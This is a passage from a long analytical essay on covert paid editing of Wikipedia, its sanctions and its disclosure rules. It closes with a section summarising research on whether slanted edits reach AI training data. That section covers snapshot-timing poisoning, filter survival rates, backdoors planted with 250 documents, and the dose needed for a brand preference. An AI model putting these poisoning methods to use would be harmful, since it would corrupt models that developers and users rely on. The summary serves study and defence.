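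CIPR responded to the story by restating its rule that practitioners should never edit an entry on a client's behalf except to remove vandalism. In the statement, which appears in Ethical Marketing News' *CIPR raises concerns over PR firm's unethical editing of Wikipedia*, its chief executive, Alastair McCapra, called such editing unethical and incompatible with the institute's code. CIPR announced no penalties in the statement. It had by then been publishing guidance on the subject for more than 13 years, so any large British agency that broke the rule probably knew about it.

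Publicity may be a heavier penalty than a ban, although it can affect people who have already left the firm. Tim Allan, who founded Portland, resigned as the British prime minister's communications chief in February 2026. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* treats the allegations against Portland as the embarrassing part of his departure, although he had stepped down as Portland's chief executive in 2019, before the network's edits of 2020 and 2021. This doesn't establish why he resigned, but other agency owners may have noticed the embarrassment.

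### The accounts were gone but the deletion remained

Web3's clearest deletion was in the article on AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa. The Gates and Rockefeller foundations set up AGRA in 2006. Its main goals were to double productivity and incomes for 30 million farming households and halve food insecurity by 2020. In 2020, a study by Timothy Wise, then at Tufts University, found that AGRA was failing to meet these goals.

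The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026) describes two of the edits that followed. An account called "Abelina Müller" removed the "Goals" section, moved its contents into a section headed "Stretegy", and changed the deadline from 2020 to 2021. Another account in the network replaced the "Evaluation" section, which cited Wise's study, with a "Publications" section that listed only AGRA's own reports.

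Wise wrote the article in The Elephant, so he has a personal stake in the dispute. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against industrial agriculture and has published his work. Their opinions of AGRA are debatable, but the edits are recorded in the page's public history.

Neither source gives the day of the deletion or of the repair, but together they narrow the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Wise publishes his study; administrators block the first accounts in the network |
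| 2020 or 2021 | The network deletes the evaluation section and changes the deadline |
| July 2021 | Somebody editing without an account deletes a separate "Critiques" section; volunteers restore it the same day |
| 2024 | Administrators take down the network |
| January 14, 2026 | The Bureau publishes its investigation |
| By March 23, 2026 | Volunteers have restored the deleted research, according to Wilmot |

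If nobody restored the section in the meantime, it was missing for between four and just over six years. For at least the last year, the accounts responsible could no longer edit. The takedown stopped the network from doing further damage, but the article stayed as the network had left it until a journalist pointed out the specific edits.

The repair also seems to have been incomplete, or else it did not last. A version of the article from August 28, 2026, or later does not include Wise's study among its 28 references. It does cite other critics of AGRA and report the Bureau's investigation. But it still lists AGRA's own publications, and one passage, under a notice that the information is out of date, still gives the end of 2021 as the deadline. Both details match the sockpuppets' edits.

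The July 2021 deletion is a useful comparison because it happened on the same page. Wise found it in the article's history, and nobody has connected it with Web3. An editor without an account replaced a long passage of criticism with a defence of AGRA's policy on genetically modified crops, and volunteers undid this within a day. The network's accounts had combined their deletions with new headings and a list of reports, which would have looked more like ordinary reorganisation. This may explain why their changes lasted longer, although two examples aren't enough to be sure.

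An AI developer could not have relied on the date of the ban to tell when the article was clean, because a snapshot from early 2025 would have come after the ban but before the repair. Leaving out everything the banned accounts wrote would not have helped either, because the main problem was a section they had deleted.

The sanctions also did not reach whoever ordered the work. Both AGRA and the Gates Foundation had hired Portland, and Wise could not establish which of them, if either, the contractor was working for. AGRA confirmed that it had hired Portland but said that it knew nothing of Web3 and that its own communications team was supposed to handle any authorised updates. The Gates Foundation said it "was not involved in any effort to edit Wikipedia pages related to AGRA".

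Wilmot told Wise that AGRA's communications staff would also have broken the terms of use. That is slightly too strict. The terms allow paid staff to edit if they disclose their employer, but the people using the Web3 accounts disclosed nothing.

### Sanctions against institutions

An institution that edits from its own offices is easier to block than a firm that edits through a hidden contractor. The Scientology case reached Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee in December 2008, and in May 2009 the committee ordered a block on all IP addresses that the Church of Scientology and its associates owned or operated. Administrators were to treat these addresses like open proxies. Anyone with a good reason to edit from a church address could ask for an exemption.

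This approach suits a group whose members share a network and coordinate their edits, because the committee did not have to identify who made each edit. But uninvolved people at the church also had to ask permission to edit, even to correct an article on an unrelated subject such as botany. A determined member could still edit from home, and nobody has measured whether church members made fewer edits to the articles after the ruling or made them from elsewhere.

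In a more dangerous case in the Middle East and North Africa, the Wikimedia Foundation announced on December 6, 2022, that it had banned 16 users for conflict-of-interest editing. Its investigation had lasted most of the year. The Foundation said that people with close ties to outside parties, which it did not name, had coordinated their edits to advance those parties' aims.

In January 2023 two human rights groups, Democracy for the Arab World Now and SMEX, alleged that the Saudi government had infiltrated Wikipedia by recruiting its administrators in the region. They also drew attention to Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sofiani, two Saudi volunteers who had been in prison since 2020. According to the groups, Khalid was serving 32 years and al-Sofiani eight.

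The Foundation disputed this account. It said its investigation had not found that the Saudi government had infiltrated Wikipedia, and that the bans were unrelated to the two men's arrests. The rights groups relied on sources they did not name, and the Foundation withheld most of its evidence. Outsiders therefore know that the Foundation found enough coordination to ban 16 people, but can't tell which governments or organisations were behind it.

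The Foundation had good reason to be discreet, since identifying an editor in such a country can put that person in prison. But secrecy also makes the bans a weaker deterrent. A public relations firm that reads about Wiki-PR can see what Wiki-PR did and what happened to it as a result, while an official in the Middle East who read the Foundation's announcement would have learned much less about which conduct led to the bans.

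A ban may also punish the wrong person. Some editors who work for a government may do so under threat, and their superiors can replace them. Banning these editors can still protect other volunteers, especially if the editors are administrators, but it has little effect on the officials who gave the orders.

### Is covert editing getting harder?

Wilmot's report also supports a more favourable view of enforcement. In March 2026 an account on X cited the investigation as proof that Wikipedia was "corrupt to its core", and Elon Musk, who owns X and the rival encyclopaedia Grokipedia, endorsed the post. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism called this "a complete distortion". Its editor, Franz Wild, said the report had shown how difficult it was to make covert paid edits, and quoted Wilmot's line that "it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia".

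There is evidence that enforcement hinders paid editing. Volunteers dismantled the network before the Bureau published anything, and they undid the July 2021 deletion within a day. If insiders described Portland's behaviour correctly, exposure also made the firm change its methods, which meant paying a contractor and risking that a former employee would talk. Some clients and agencies may have decided that the service was no longer worth buying, but those decisions would not have appeared in news coverage.

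But even when it is hard to add misinformation to Wikipedia, it can be fairly easy to mislead readers by removing an unwelcome fact, as with the furniture company's recall. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that "small Wikipedia edits punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them. The AGRA deletions were larger but still easy to overlook.

Wilmot's evidence also comes from one network that volunteers had already caught, so it can't show how hard paid editing is for people who haven't been caught. She told The Elephant that the network was probably the tip of an iceberg, a reasonable suspicion that her evidence can't confirm.

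If the former employees told the truth, the two long cases show that bans failed to end paid editing at particular firms. They are weaker evidence that sanctions pushed the same work elsewhere. Status Labs existed before the ban on Wiki-PR, so its founders did not create it to escape the ban. Portland's case is stronger evidence, because insiders said the firm used contractors in response to exposure, but nobody has compared how many edits it arranged before and after the exposure.

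### How researchers could measure deterrence

A study would first need to measure more than the number of covert edits that volunteers catch, because that number depends on both how many covert edits are made and what share of them volunteers detect.

Suppose a firm makes 100 covert edits in the year before a ban, and volunteers detect 40 of them. After the ban, it hires a careful contractor who makes 80 covert edits, and volunteers detect 8. Detected edits have fallen by 80% but covert edits by only 20%, so most of the ban's apparent success comes from better concealment.

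Researchers could get around this by starting with clients instead of accounts. Public records list some of an agency's clients, and Wise could tell from them that both AGRA and the Gates Foundation had hired Portland. A team could collect every change to those clients' articles for several years before and after a sanction, which would include changes made by any contractor who took over the work. Reviewers who did not know the date or the account would judge whether each change removed well-sourced criticism or added unsupported praise.

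The team would also need a comparison group of similar organisations whose agencies had not faced a sanction. Say that slanted changes to the clients' articles fall from 40 a year to 30, while those in the comparison group fall from 40 to 36. Four of the ten fewer changes probably have some other cause, such as better patrolling across the whole site. The sanction's estimated effect is the remaining six, or 15% of the original number:

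(30 − 40) − (36 − 40) = −6

This estimate would still include edits by clients' own staff and by unpaid admirers, and it would miss clients whose names never appear in public records. Volunteers tend to catch firms during unusually active periods, so the firms' editing would probably decline somewhat even without a ban. The study would have to continue for years, since the edits that former employees attributed to Status Labs came two and three years after the ban on Wiki-PR. If sanctioning one firm frightened its competitors, the comparison group would improve too, making the sanction look less effective than it was.

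The Wikimedia Foundation could run a stronger test with the letters it already sends to sellers every week. It can't pursue every seller at once, so it could list similar cases and choose at random which sellers to write to first. Researchers could then compare the articles of clients whose sellers had received a letter with those of clients whose sellers had not yet received one.

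## Do disclosure rules bring paid editing into the open?

Blocks and bans deal with people who have already broken the rules. Disclosure rules may matter more to people who would rather follow the rules, such as a press officer who finds a mistake in the article about their company and wants it fixed without ending up in the newspapers. Wikipedia gives that person a way to request the correction openly. If the process is slow or embarrassing, quietly editing the page will look more attractive.

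### How a declared editor gets a change made

Suppose the article about the furniture company gives the wrong year for its recall. The Signpost's *Paid editing*, an advice essay written by 38 editors, advises a paid editor who notices the error to declare the connection and leave the correction to a volunteer. The paid editor posts a request on the article's talk page and adds a template, a short code that puts the request in a queue. The volunteer who picks it up can make the change, adjust it or decline. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline also tells declared editors to keep discussions short and not to review affected articles.

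In 2019 The Signpost complained that volunteers considered these requests "at an unknown date according to unspecified criteria", and that newcomers faced about a dozen competing pages on where to start. It also blamed the requesters, too many of whom wrote very long requests or had unrealistic goals. Wikipedia's edit requests page warns that a request may go unanswered if it is too complicated or if its sources are behind a paywall.

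Some editors who declare a conflict of interest wait months for an answer to their edit requests. In October 2022 one wrote on the talk page of Wikipedia's WikiProject Edit requests that a request had been pending since July and that the silence was "discouraging". Someone from the software company Diligent also asked there about two open requests. But people who get a quick answer have no reason to post on that page, so we can't infer the usual wait from these complaints.

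The best available estimate of how often the route is used comes from Ed Sussman, a paid editor who declares his clients. In a comment under Smallbones's *"Catch and Kill" on Wikipedia* (2019), he estimated that declared editors made two or three requests a day, against more than 45,000 daily edits to Wikipedia. He was arguing that secret editing was the real problem, so he had a reason to make the declared part look small. The ORES paper from the same year put daily edits to English Wikipedia about three times higher. By either count, there was less than one declared request per 10,000 edits. But most of those edits had nothing to do with anybody's business, so the ratio doesn't measure what share of paid editing is declared.

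### What public relations staff reported

Marcia DiStaso, a public relations researcher at Pennsylvania State University, surveyed practitioners about Wikipedia in early 2012 and again a year later. The table combines results from DiStaso (2012), *Measuring Public Relations Wikipedia Engagement*, and DiStaso (2013), *Perceptions of Wikipedia by Public Relations Professionals*.

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
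| People surveyed | 1,284 | 1,543 |
| Unfamiliar with Jimmy Wales's "bright line" against direct editing | 64% | 63% |
| Had edited their company's or client's article directly | 31% | 34% |
| Had used the talk page | 12% | 14% |
| Talk-page users who got a reply within hours | 25% | 25% |
| … within days | 40% | 51% |
| … within weeks | 12% | 10% |
| … never | 24% | 13% |

Only 139 people answered the question about reply times in 2012, and 119 in 2013. Fewer requests went unanswered in the second year, but DiStaso found no statistically significant difference in reply times between the two surveys.

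More than twice as many people had edited directly as had used the talk page, and direct editing usually worked. In 2012, 77% of those who had tried it said that at least half of their edits survived. Of the direct editors, 41% had never heard of the rule, while others knew about it and edited anyway. In 2013, one person describing how they had dealt with an error that might harm a company's reputation wrote that after editing openly the team "had to log on as another user to correct it".

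Practitioners also reported many errors in the articles about their companies or clients. In 2012, 406 said the article contained factual errors, 273 said it did not, and 310 did not know. DiStaso left out the last group and reported that 60% of the articles had errors. Tony1 and Smallbones pointed out in *Spin doctors spin Jimmy's "bright line"* (*The Signpost*, 2012) that including that group would reduce the figure to 41%. A commenter replied that if everyone in that group had checked and found an error, it would be 72%.

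The larger problem is that nobody checked the reported errors. Respondents did not have to identify a specific error, and the list of possible errors included spelling and "criticisms", which a company may dislike even when they are accurate. People with a grievance about their article were also more likely to answer. Some news outlets then reported that most of Wikipedia contained errors. DiStaso herself called this incorrect in the Institute for Public Relations' *There's improvement but problems with Wikipedia's bright line rule continue*. The surveys are better evidence of what practitioners did than of how accurate the articles were.

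Both surveys came before June 2014, when disclosure became compulsory, so they can't show whether the new rule changed anyone's behaviour. The 2012 survey also included no question about whether respondents who edited directly had stated their affiliation. To measure the rule's effect, someone would have to ask a similar group the same questions after 2014, plus one about disclosure.

### BP's text lost its label

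In 2012 an employee of the oil company BP did almost exactly what Wikipedia asks. His user page identified him as a BP employee, and according to HuffPost (2013) he appeared not to have edited the company's article himself. He wrote drafts and left volunteers to decide what to do with them. At least two volunteers put his text into the article without mentioning its source. Some of it covered environmental subjects and drilling in the Canadian oil sands.

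Vice's *For over a year BP has systematically worked to rewrite its Wikipedia* quotes an editor's estimate of how much of BP's Wikipedia article the company had written. Volunteers had added at least 4,055 words of BP's text between July 2012 and March 2013, and the article was 9,215 words long on March 19. BP had therefore written 44% of the article, if all of those words were still there. The estimate doesn't measure slant, because one sentence about an oil spill can change an article's meaning more than a thousand harmless words about refineries.

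Readers saw no notice that BP had written any of the page. The page history would have misled them too, because it credits each passage to the account that added it, and a volunteer had copied in the BP employee's text. A researcher who traced the oil sands passage to the volunteer's account would have found no declared interest, because the employee had made his declaration on his own account.

The volunteers could have prevented this by naming BP in their edit summaries. The terms of use still don't clearly require that, because the duty to disclose falls on people who receive compensation, and the volunteers were unpaid.

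### Ed Sussman's open lobbying

By October 2019 Sussman of the firm WhiteHatWiki, a lawyer and former journalist, had declared about 50 clients, including NBC News and the news site Axios. In March of that year HuffPost reviewed his requests and described how he got results.

Sussman suggested changes to the article about Jonathan Swan, an Axios reporter. The article mentioned that Swan had once wrongly reported the resignation of a senior Justice Department official. Sussman proposed replacing that sentence with a paragraph that began by calling Swan "the first to report" the resignation and explained the mistake afterwards. Volunteers approved most of the changes he suggested for the page.

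A longer argument took place over the article on Noah Oppenheim, then president of NBC News. Sussman objected to a short section about how NBC had handled Ronan Farrow's reporting on the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The talk page reached about 12,000 words, more than ten times the length of the article. Smallbones calculated that Sussman wrote 48% of it, in 59 edits over less than three months. Most of the editors in a formal discussion decided to leave the section out.

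HuffPost found that Sussman had contacted several of the editors who sided with him. Wikipedia lets people ask others for their views, but not to sway the result. Sussman denied directing a network of friendly accounts and said he had no connection with the people who removed the section. Farrow later accused him in a book of whitewashing, and Sussman replied that Farrow had copied the allegation from HuffPost without contacting him.

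Whoever is right about the contacts, disclosure did not even out the time each side could spend arguing. Sussman was paid to continue, while the volunteers had to respond in their spare time or give up. Under Wikipedia's guidance, nobody has to engage in long or repetitive discussion with a paid editor. But a volunteer who walks away may leave the decision to people who agree with the client.

Sussman also wrote most of the article about Andrew Lack, then chairman of NBC News. A volunteer approved the draft within five hours without changing a word. Until October 2019, the article did not mention Weinstein or Matt Lauer, the NBC presenter dismissed over a complaint of sexual misconduct. Sussman pointed out that he had submitted it in August 2016, more than a year before either story broke. That is a fair defence of the draft, but a declared editor has no duty to add unfavourable news later,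 and no volunteer added any for two years.

Sussman's website assures clients that an article "looks exactly the same" to an outsider after he has worked on it. As with the BP article, readers would have had to open the talk page to learn that he was involved.

Disclosure did make his work much easier to investigate. HuffPost could use public pages to identify clients, compare his proposed wording with the original and see who had agreed to it. The Wall Street Journal, by contrast, needed unnamed sources to connect the account Jppcap with Status Labs, and it reported the connection about three years after the Theranos edits.

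HuffPost argued that Sussman's changes could last longer than secret ones, because volunteers reverse secret edits once they discover them. The article on AGRA suggests that volunteers don't always do this, since its evaluation section was still missing after administrators had blocked the accounts. But a change that volunteers have debated and approved is probably harder to undo, because anyone who wants to reopen it has to argue against a recorded decision.

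### Can an investigator have clients?

In 2025, a CheckUser on Serbian Wikipedia acknowledged editing for pay. A CheckUser with clients could overlook a client's sockpuppets or look harder at a competitor's. The acknowledgement does not show that this CheckUser did either.

The disclosure rule leaves open whether a CheckUser should also edit for pay. According to The Signpost, English Wikipedia's editors debated the same question about administrators in 2015 and 2017, and both times failed to agree on whether to bar them from paid editing altogether. The site does restrict the use of administrators' tools for paid work, but ordinary editors would struggle to enforce a similar limit on CheckUsers because they can't see the data a CheckUser has looked at. A declaration helps here only if another CheckUser then takes over any case involving the client.

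### The promise of eleven agencies

In June 2014, a few days before disclosure became compulsory, eleven public relations firms published a joint statement on Wikipedia. William Beutler, a consultant who had edited the site since 2006, had gathered them and several Wikipedians at a closed meeting in Washington. The ed17 (2014) reported in *PR agencies commit to ethical interactions with Wikipedia* that the signatories included five of the world's ten largest agencies. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia and Public Relations* (2014) lists Edelman, Ogilvy & Mather and Burson-Marsteller among the signatories.

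The firms promised to learn how Wikipedia works, follow its policies and the terms of use, and encourage clients and other agencies to do the same. They also promised to investigate possible violations by their own staff "to the extent we become aware" of them, and to correct them "as appropriate and consistent with our policies". Each firm was therefore responsible for investigating itself, and had no duty to look for violations or publish what it found.

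Some Wikipedians laughed at the pledge, and one compared it to foxes offering to guard chickens. Smallbones argued that public relations staff owe loyalty to whoever pays them and so would always leave out unflattering facts. Another editor, Ironholds, thought the pledge would still help, because journalists would enjoy catching a firm that had publicly promised not to edit secretly. That seems the best argument for the pledge, though it depends on somebody catching the firm.

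One public relations practitioner who supported the pledge conceded in *International agency manifesto pledges respect for Wikipedia community* (2014) that it would not stop breaches. Bell Pottinger, which had been caught altering clients' articles two and a half years earlier, had not signed, but it told The Independent that it supported the pledge and already followed Wikipedia's policies.

Nobody seems to have published a check on whether the eleven firms kept their word, though a partial check would be fairly simple. Researchers could take the clients that each firm names publicly, look for declared accounts and requests on those clients' talk pages, and ask the firms how they handled their other clients. A lack of declarations wouldn't prove a breach, because most clients probably never ask for Wikipedia work. The check also wouldn't reveal an arrangement like the one insiders described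 at Portland, where the agency paid an outside contractor.

### What researchers can count on OpenStreetMap

Companies including Apple, Microsoft and Facebook pay teams to improve OpenStreetMap. When a company publishes its team's accounts, researchers can separate the team's edits from everyone else's. In *Corporate Editors in the Evolving Landscape of OpenStreetMap*, Anderson, Sarkar and Palen (2019) counted more than 17 million edits by paid contributors over five years. They also found that the companies worked mostly on roads. Other mappers edited more buildings and places such as shops, and on average they still made most of the edits.

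A year later, Anderson and Sarkar (2020), in *Curious Cases of Corporations in OpenStreetMap*, reported that members of corporate teams were the last to edit nearly 17% of the world's road network. The share that companies drew could be higher or lower, because a road drawn by a volunteer counts as corporate if a company employee later adds a speed limit, and a road drawn by an employee stops counting if a volunteer later corrects its name.

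Paid editors can also have a strong local influence that global figures don't show. *A 2021 Update on Paid Editing in OpenStreetMap* (2021) breaks the edits down by country and month, and shows that paid editors made most of the edits in Botswana for at least part of the period. In *New paper "Corporate Mapping in OpenStreetMap"*, its summary of a later study, the German research institute HeiGIT reports that 36 countries accounted for 88% of corporate mapping between 2016 and 2024.

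That study also found that corporate edits had declined since 2021 even though more companies were taking part. The companies may have been mapping less, but the count could also have fallen because some had stopped listing their accounts or had moved work to contractors. Other researchers have used machine learning to look for corporate mappers missing from the lists. The errors of these tools, like those of software for detecting paid editing on Wikipedia, are hard to measure because nobody knows every case they should catch.

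Wikipedia has no comparable estimate of how much of its text comes from declared editors. This is partly because editors can declare in several places and, as BP's case showed, the declared author may not be the person who adds the text. Companies might also declare more readily on OpenStreetMap even if both sites had identical rules, because they have less to hide there. A delivery firm that corrects a one-way street benefits from the accurate map, as do other drivers, whereas a firm that deletes a scandal from Wikipedia benefits only while readers don't know about it.

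### The missing denominator

To find out whether disclosure rules have brought paid editing into the open, researchers would need to know what share of all paid editors declare themselves:

share in the open = declared ÷ (declared + caught + undetected)

The public record allows at least a rough count of the paid editors who disclose and those who are caught, but not of those who remain undetected. Suppose Wikipedia has 300 declared paid editors and volunteers have caught another 100. If 100 more remain undetected, 60% of paid editors have disclosed. If 2,600 remain undetected, only 10% have. The public record would be the same in both cases.

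A rise in declarations doesn't show whether secret editing has fallen either. If the number of declared editors doubled from 300 to 600, the extra 300 might have given up editing secretly, which would mean secret editing fell. They might also be new arrivals whose employers started paying for Wikipedia work because the rules made it respectable, which would leave secret editing unchanged.

Researchers can estimate the share of paid editors who disclose within smaller groups. Bilby listed 285 Upwork sellers and found that only one had disclosed an account, a rate of less than half a per cent among freelancers on that marketplace. However, Bilby could have missed declarations that sellers did not link to their profiles. The list also leaves out in-house press officers and large agencies, who have more reputation to protect and may declare more often.

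Practitioners who edited secretly and were never caught can admit it in an anonymous survey, as the one who logged on as another user did. But DiStaso's respondents chose whether to take part, so their answers can't represent the whole profession. A better survey would randomly select companies with Wikipedia articles and ask whether anyone had worked on the article for them in the past year and whether that person had declared it. Some respondents would still lie or not know what an agency had done for them, so the survey would probably underestimate undisclosed editing, but it would include people who are missing from lists of blocked accounts.

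### Does disclosure only burden honest editors?

Sussman told HuffPost that most of the business went to firms that skipped the queue and disclosed nothing. The Signpost's essay warns paid editors that they should expect suspicion or even hostility from volunteers and that any controversy may also harm the client.

Press coverage may discourage disclosure more than the queue does. BP, NBC and Axios drew hostile articles about work that had been declared. A company that read those articles might conclude that disclosure mainly helps journalists find its work. Fear of bad publicity was already one reason respondents to DiStaso's 2012 survey had left their articles alone.

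The main reply is that a disclosure rule gives enforcers a clear breach to act on. Failing to declare is a violation even if every sentence is accurate, so a volunteer who suspects a paid editor doesn't have to show that the edits are biased, which can mean weeks of argument about tone and sources. The volunteer can begin by asking the editor, which The Signpost describes as recommended procedure. An editor who made an honest mistake can then declare, and one who lies gives administrators further grounds for a block if the truth comes out. Even an unanswered question can have an effect, as when Swmmng stopped creating articles about David Woodard on the day a volunteer asked about them.

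Asking editors about paid editing risks publicizing weak accusations. In 2023 Jimmy Wales publicly asked an editor about a "credible report" that the editor had been recommending a paid editing firm. According to The Signpost, the report was much less credible than he had said. The disclosure rule makes the offence clearer but doesn't make payment easier to prove, and a freelancer who uses a new account for every job can ignore the question.

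The disclosure rule is still worth keeping. Dropping it would not stop secret editing and would remove the records that let outsiders examine Sussman's work. But the rule does place too heavy a burden on editors who disclose. Much of that burden comes from how volunteers handle these editors' requests, which the volunteers could change.

Sussman proposed removing the secret editors' advantage by having experienced volunteers review every edit before publication. Newslinger replied that this would overwhelm the volunteers, since most edits have nothing wrong with them. Reviewing the 142,000 daily edits reported in the ORES paper would take about 2,370 hours a day at one minute each. If Sussman's estimate of two or three declared requests a day was right, volunteers could spend an hour on each and need at most three hours a day.

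## Does covert editing reach AI models?

AI developers have almost certainly trained models on covert paid edits, because some of these edits have stayed in articles for years. It is much less clear that any model answers questions differently as a result. For an edit to change what a chatbot answers from memory, four things have to happen:

1. The edit is still in the article when Wikimedia takes the snapshot.
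2. The developer's filters keep the article.
3. The model learns something from the altered passage.
4. What the model learned affects the answers people get.

The overall chance is the product of the four, each worked out on the assumption that the edit has got that far:

P(changed answer) = P(in snapshot) × P(kept) × P(learned) × P(affects answers)

An edit that is sure to be in the snapshot and pass the filters may still make no difference if the model barely learns from it. Researchers have tested each of these steps in some form, but mostly with other kinds of text.

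| Link | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | How quickly volunteers revert edits, and when snapshots happen | How long hidden paid edits usually last |
| Filtering | Whether text planted in web comments survives | Whether any filter catches a slanted edit in a wiki article |
| Learning | Secret triggers, brand preferences, state media, edits by volunteer campaigners | Paid edits, and deletions of any kind |
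| Answers | State media | Wiki edits |

Retrieval skips this chain, because the chatbot reads the live page.

### An edit that lasts four years

English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, according to Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Suppose the furniture company's employee deleted the sentence about the recall on March 10, 2021, and a volunteer restored it on January 15, 2025. If Wikimedia kept to that schedule throughout, these snapshots would lack the sentence:

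| Period | Snapshots |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 1 |
| April to December 2021 | 18 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 72 |
| January 2025 | 1 |
| Total | 92 |

The edit would be hard for a developer to avoid, because all 92 snapshots from nearly four years contain it. A developer normally uses only one snapshot, so the model would not see the altered article 92 times. Developers also reuse old snapshots, so the altered version could enter new models well after January 2025. The dates are invented but realistic, since the article on AGRA went without its evaluation section for about as long.

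Suppose a vandal replaces the same article with an insult at a random time, and a volunteer reverts the edit five minutes later. Wikimedia copies each article about 24 times a year, or once every 21,900 minutes, so the chance that a copy includes the insult is 5 in 21,900, or about 1 in 4,400. Fast reverts therefore protect training data well against ordinary vandalism, but not against edits that nobody notices.

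Carlini and colleagues studied what a vandal could achieve by timing edits to Wikipedia. The snapshot schedule was public, so an attacker could try to place an edit just before the copy was made. The researchers estimated how precisely an outsider could predict that moment, and they used 18 months of edits, up to June 2022, to measure how long reverts took. About 32% of reverts took more than an hour. They concluded that an attacker could have got malicious text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and that many other language editions were more vulnerable.

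Carlini and colleagues altered no articles, and they told Wikipedia about the weakness. The 6.5% is a 2023 estimate of what was possible, not a count of actual edits. It doesn't account for the blocks and limits on rapid editing that would probably have stopped anyone who tried it on that scale. The attacker they studied had to time edits carefully because volunteers would soon undo them, but a paid editor whose work looks like ordinary tidying doesn't need to do that.

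### Do the filters catch it?

Developers' filters mostly remove pages that are too short, in the wrong language, repetitive or badly written. The article about the furniture company has none of these faults, with or without the sentence about the recall. No common filter checks whether an article leaves out something it should include.

The best measurements of filtering come from much rougher material, the comments under ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting text in these comments on stored copies of pages from Common Crawl. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the cleaning filters then kept 5.5% of the pages that held them. Multiplying these rates suggests that planted text would survive on about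 0.13% of all pages.

That is a small share, but pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful difference. The filters therefore weren't singling out planted text. They score a whole page at once, often by how closely it resembles a source such as Wikipedia. A hidden edit in Wikipedia can reach training data far more easily, because developers have already chosen the site for its quality.

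Some developers filter for hidden interests when they know which subjects to worry about. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes extra filtering of Russian-language data to reduce state propaganda. That approach suits subjects on which a government controls much of what people publish. It would be harder to apply to Wikipedia, where a publicist's sentence may appear between two written by disinterested volunteers.

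Outsiders can sometimes test whether a particular text reached a model's training data. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, gave the opening sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training, and checked whether the model would continue them. According to the lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But the lab could not get it to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

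So a page's presence in the archive does not guarantee that a model learned from it. That learning is also hard to rule out, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

The lab also got the model to reproduce a press release in which China's state television network promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. Of the texts in these tests, the press release is closest to a hidden paid editor's work because someone with a stake wrote it to improve how others see a subject, although a press release names its sender.

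### What 250 documents can do

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment so far on poisoning a model's initial training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes how they planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, using documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce nonsense after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

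The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size. Earlier research had assumed instead that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

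The result held for a second behaviour, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean data gradually weakened this language switch. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or for more complex behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up a year later, found that a more harmful triggered behaviour survived later training on clean data and grew stronger as models got larger.

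The experiment tested a triggered behaviour, not a slanted belief, so it doesn't show that 250 paid edits could rewrite a company's reputation in every future model. The trigger phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the data, so the 250 documents had no competition. A claim that the furniture company has never recalled a product would have to compete with news reports, official safety notices and customer complaints. The number of documents needed to outweigh them presumably depends on how many of those sources there are. This is an inference, since nobody has planted a trigger and a slanted claim in the same models and compared the two.

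Experiments on false beliefs have used far more text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained a finished chat model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 invented documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. In one case, the claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when 350°F is normal. The models often applied such claims to related tasks and kept to them when a second model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were much more fragile.

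The researchers used 40,000 documents, but fewer might also work. The role of plausibility is worrying for wikis because hidden paid editors nearly always make plausible changes. If the edits are about an obscure company, a model will also have learned little that contradicts them.

### A preference for one brand

Graf and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what a company might pay for. They trained small models from scratch, without a trigger, on web text that included short passages favouring one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then took new statements comparing the two brands and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the version favouring the promoted brand than to the same text with the names swapped. A neutral model would score around 50%.

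The table gives the results for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights, averaged over three pairs of brands. Chat tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, used no planted text.

| Planted share of training tokens | Preference before chat tuning | Preference after chat tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
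| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest dose produced a clear slant before chat tuning, but most of it was gone afterwards. About 40% of the slant remained in the smallest model, which has 65 million weights, compared with less than 15% in the two largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for a triggered behaviour, which is another reason not to treat a slant and a triggered behaviour as interchangeable.

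Even the smallest dose was far more text than a paid editor would typically add. A model of this size was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.001% is roughly 520,000 tokens praising one brand. A 25-word sentence on Wikipedia, seen six times during training, comes to about 200 tokens. Graf and colleagues therefore showed that ordinary-looking text can bias a model, but they did not show that a typical paid edit adds enough text to do so.

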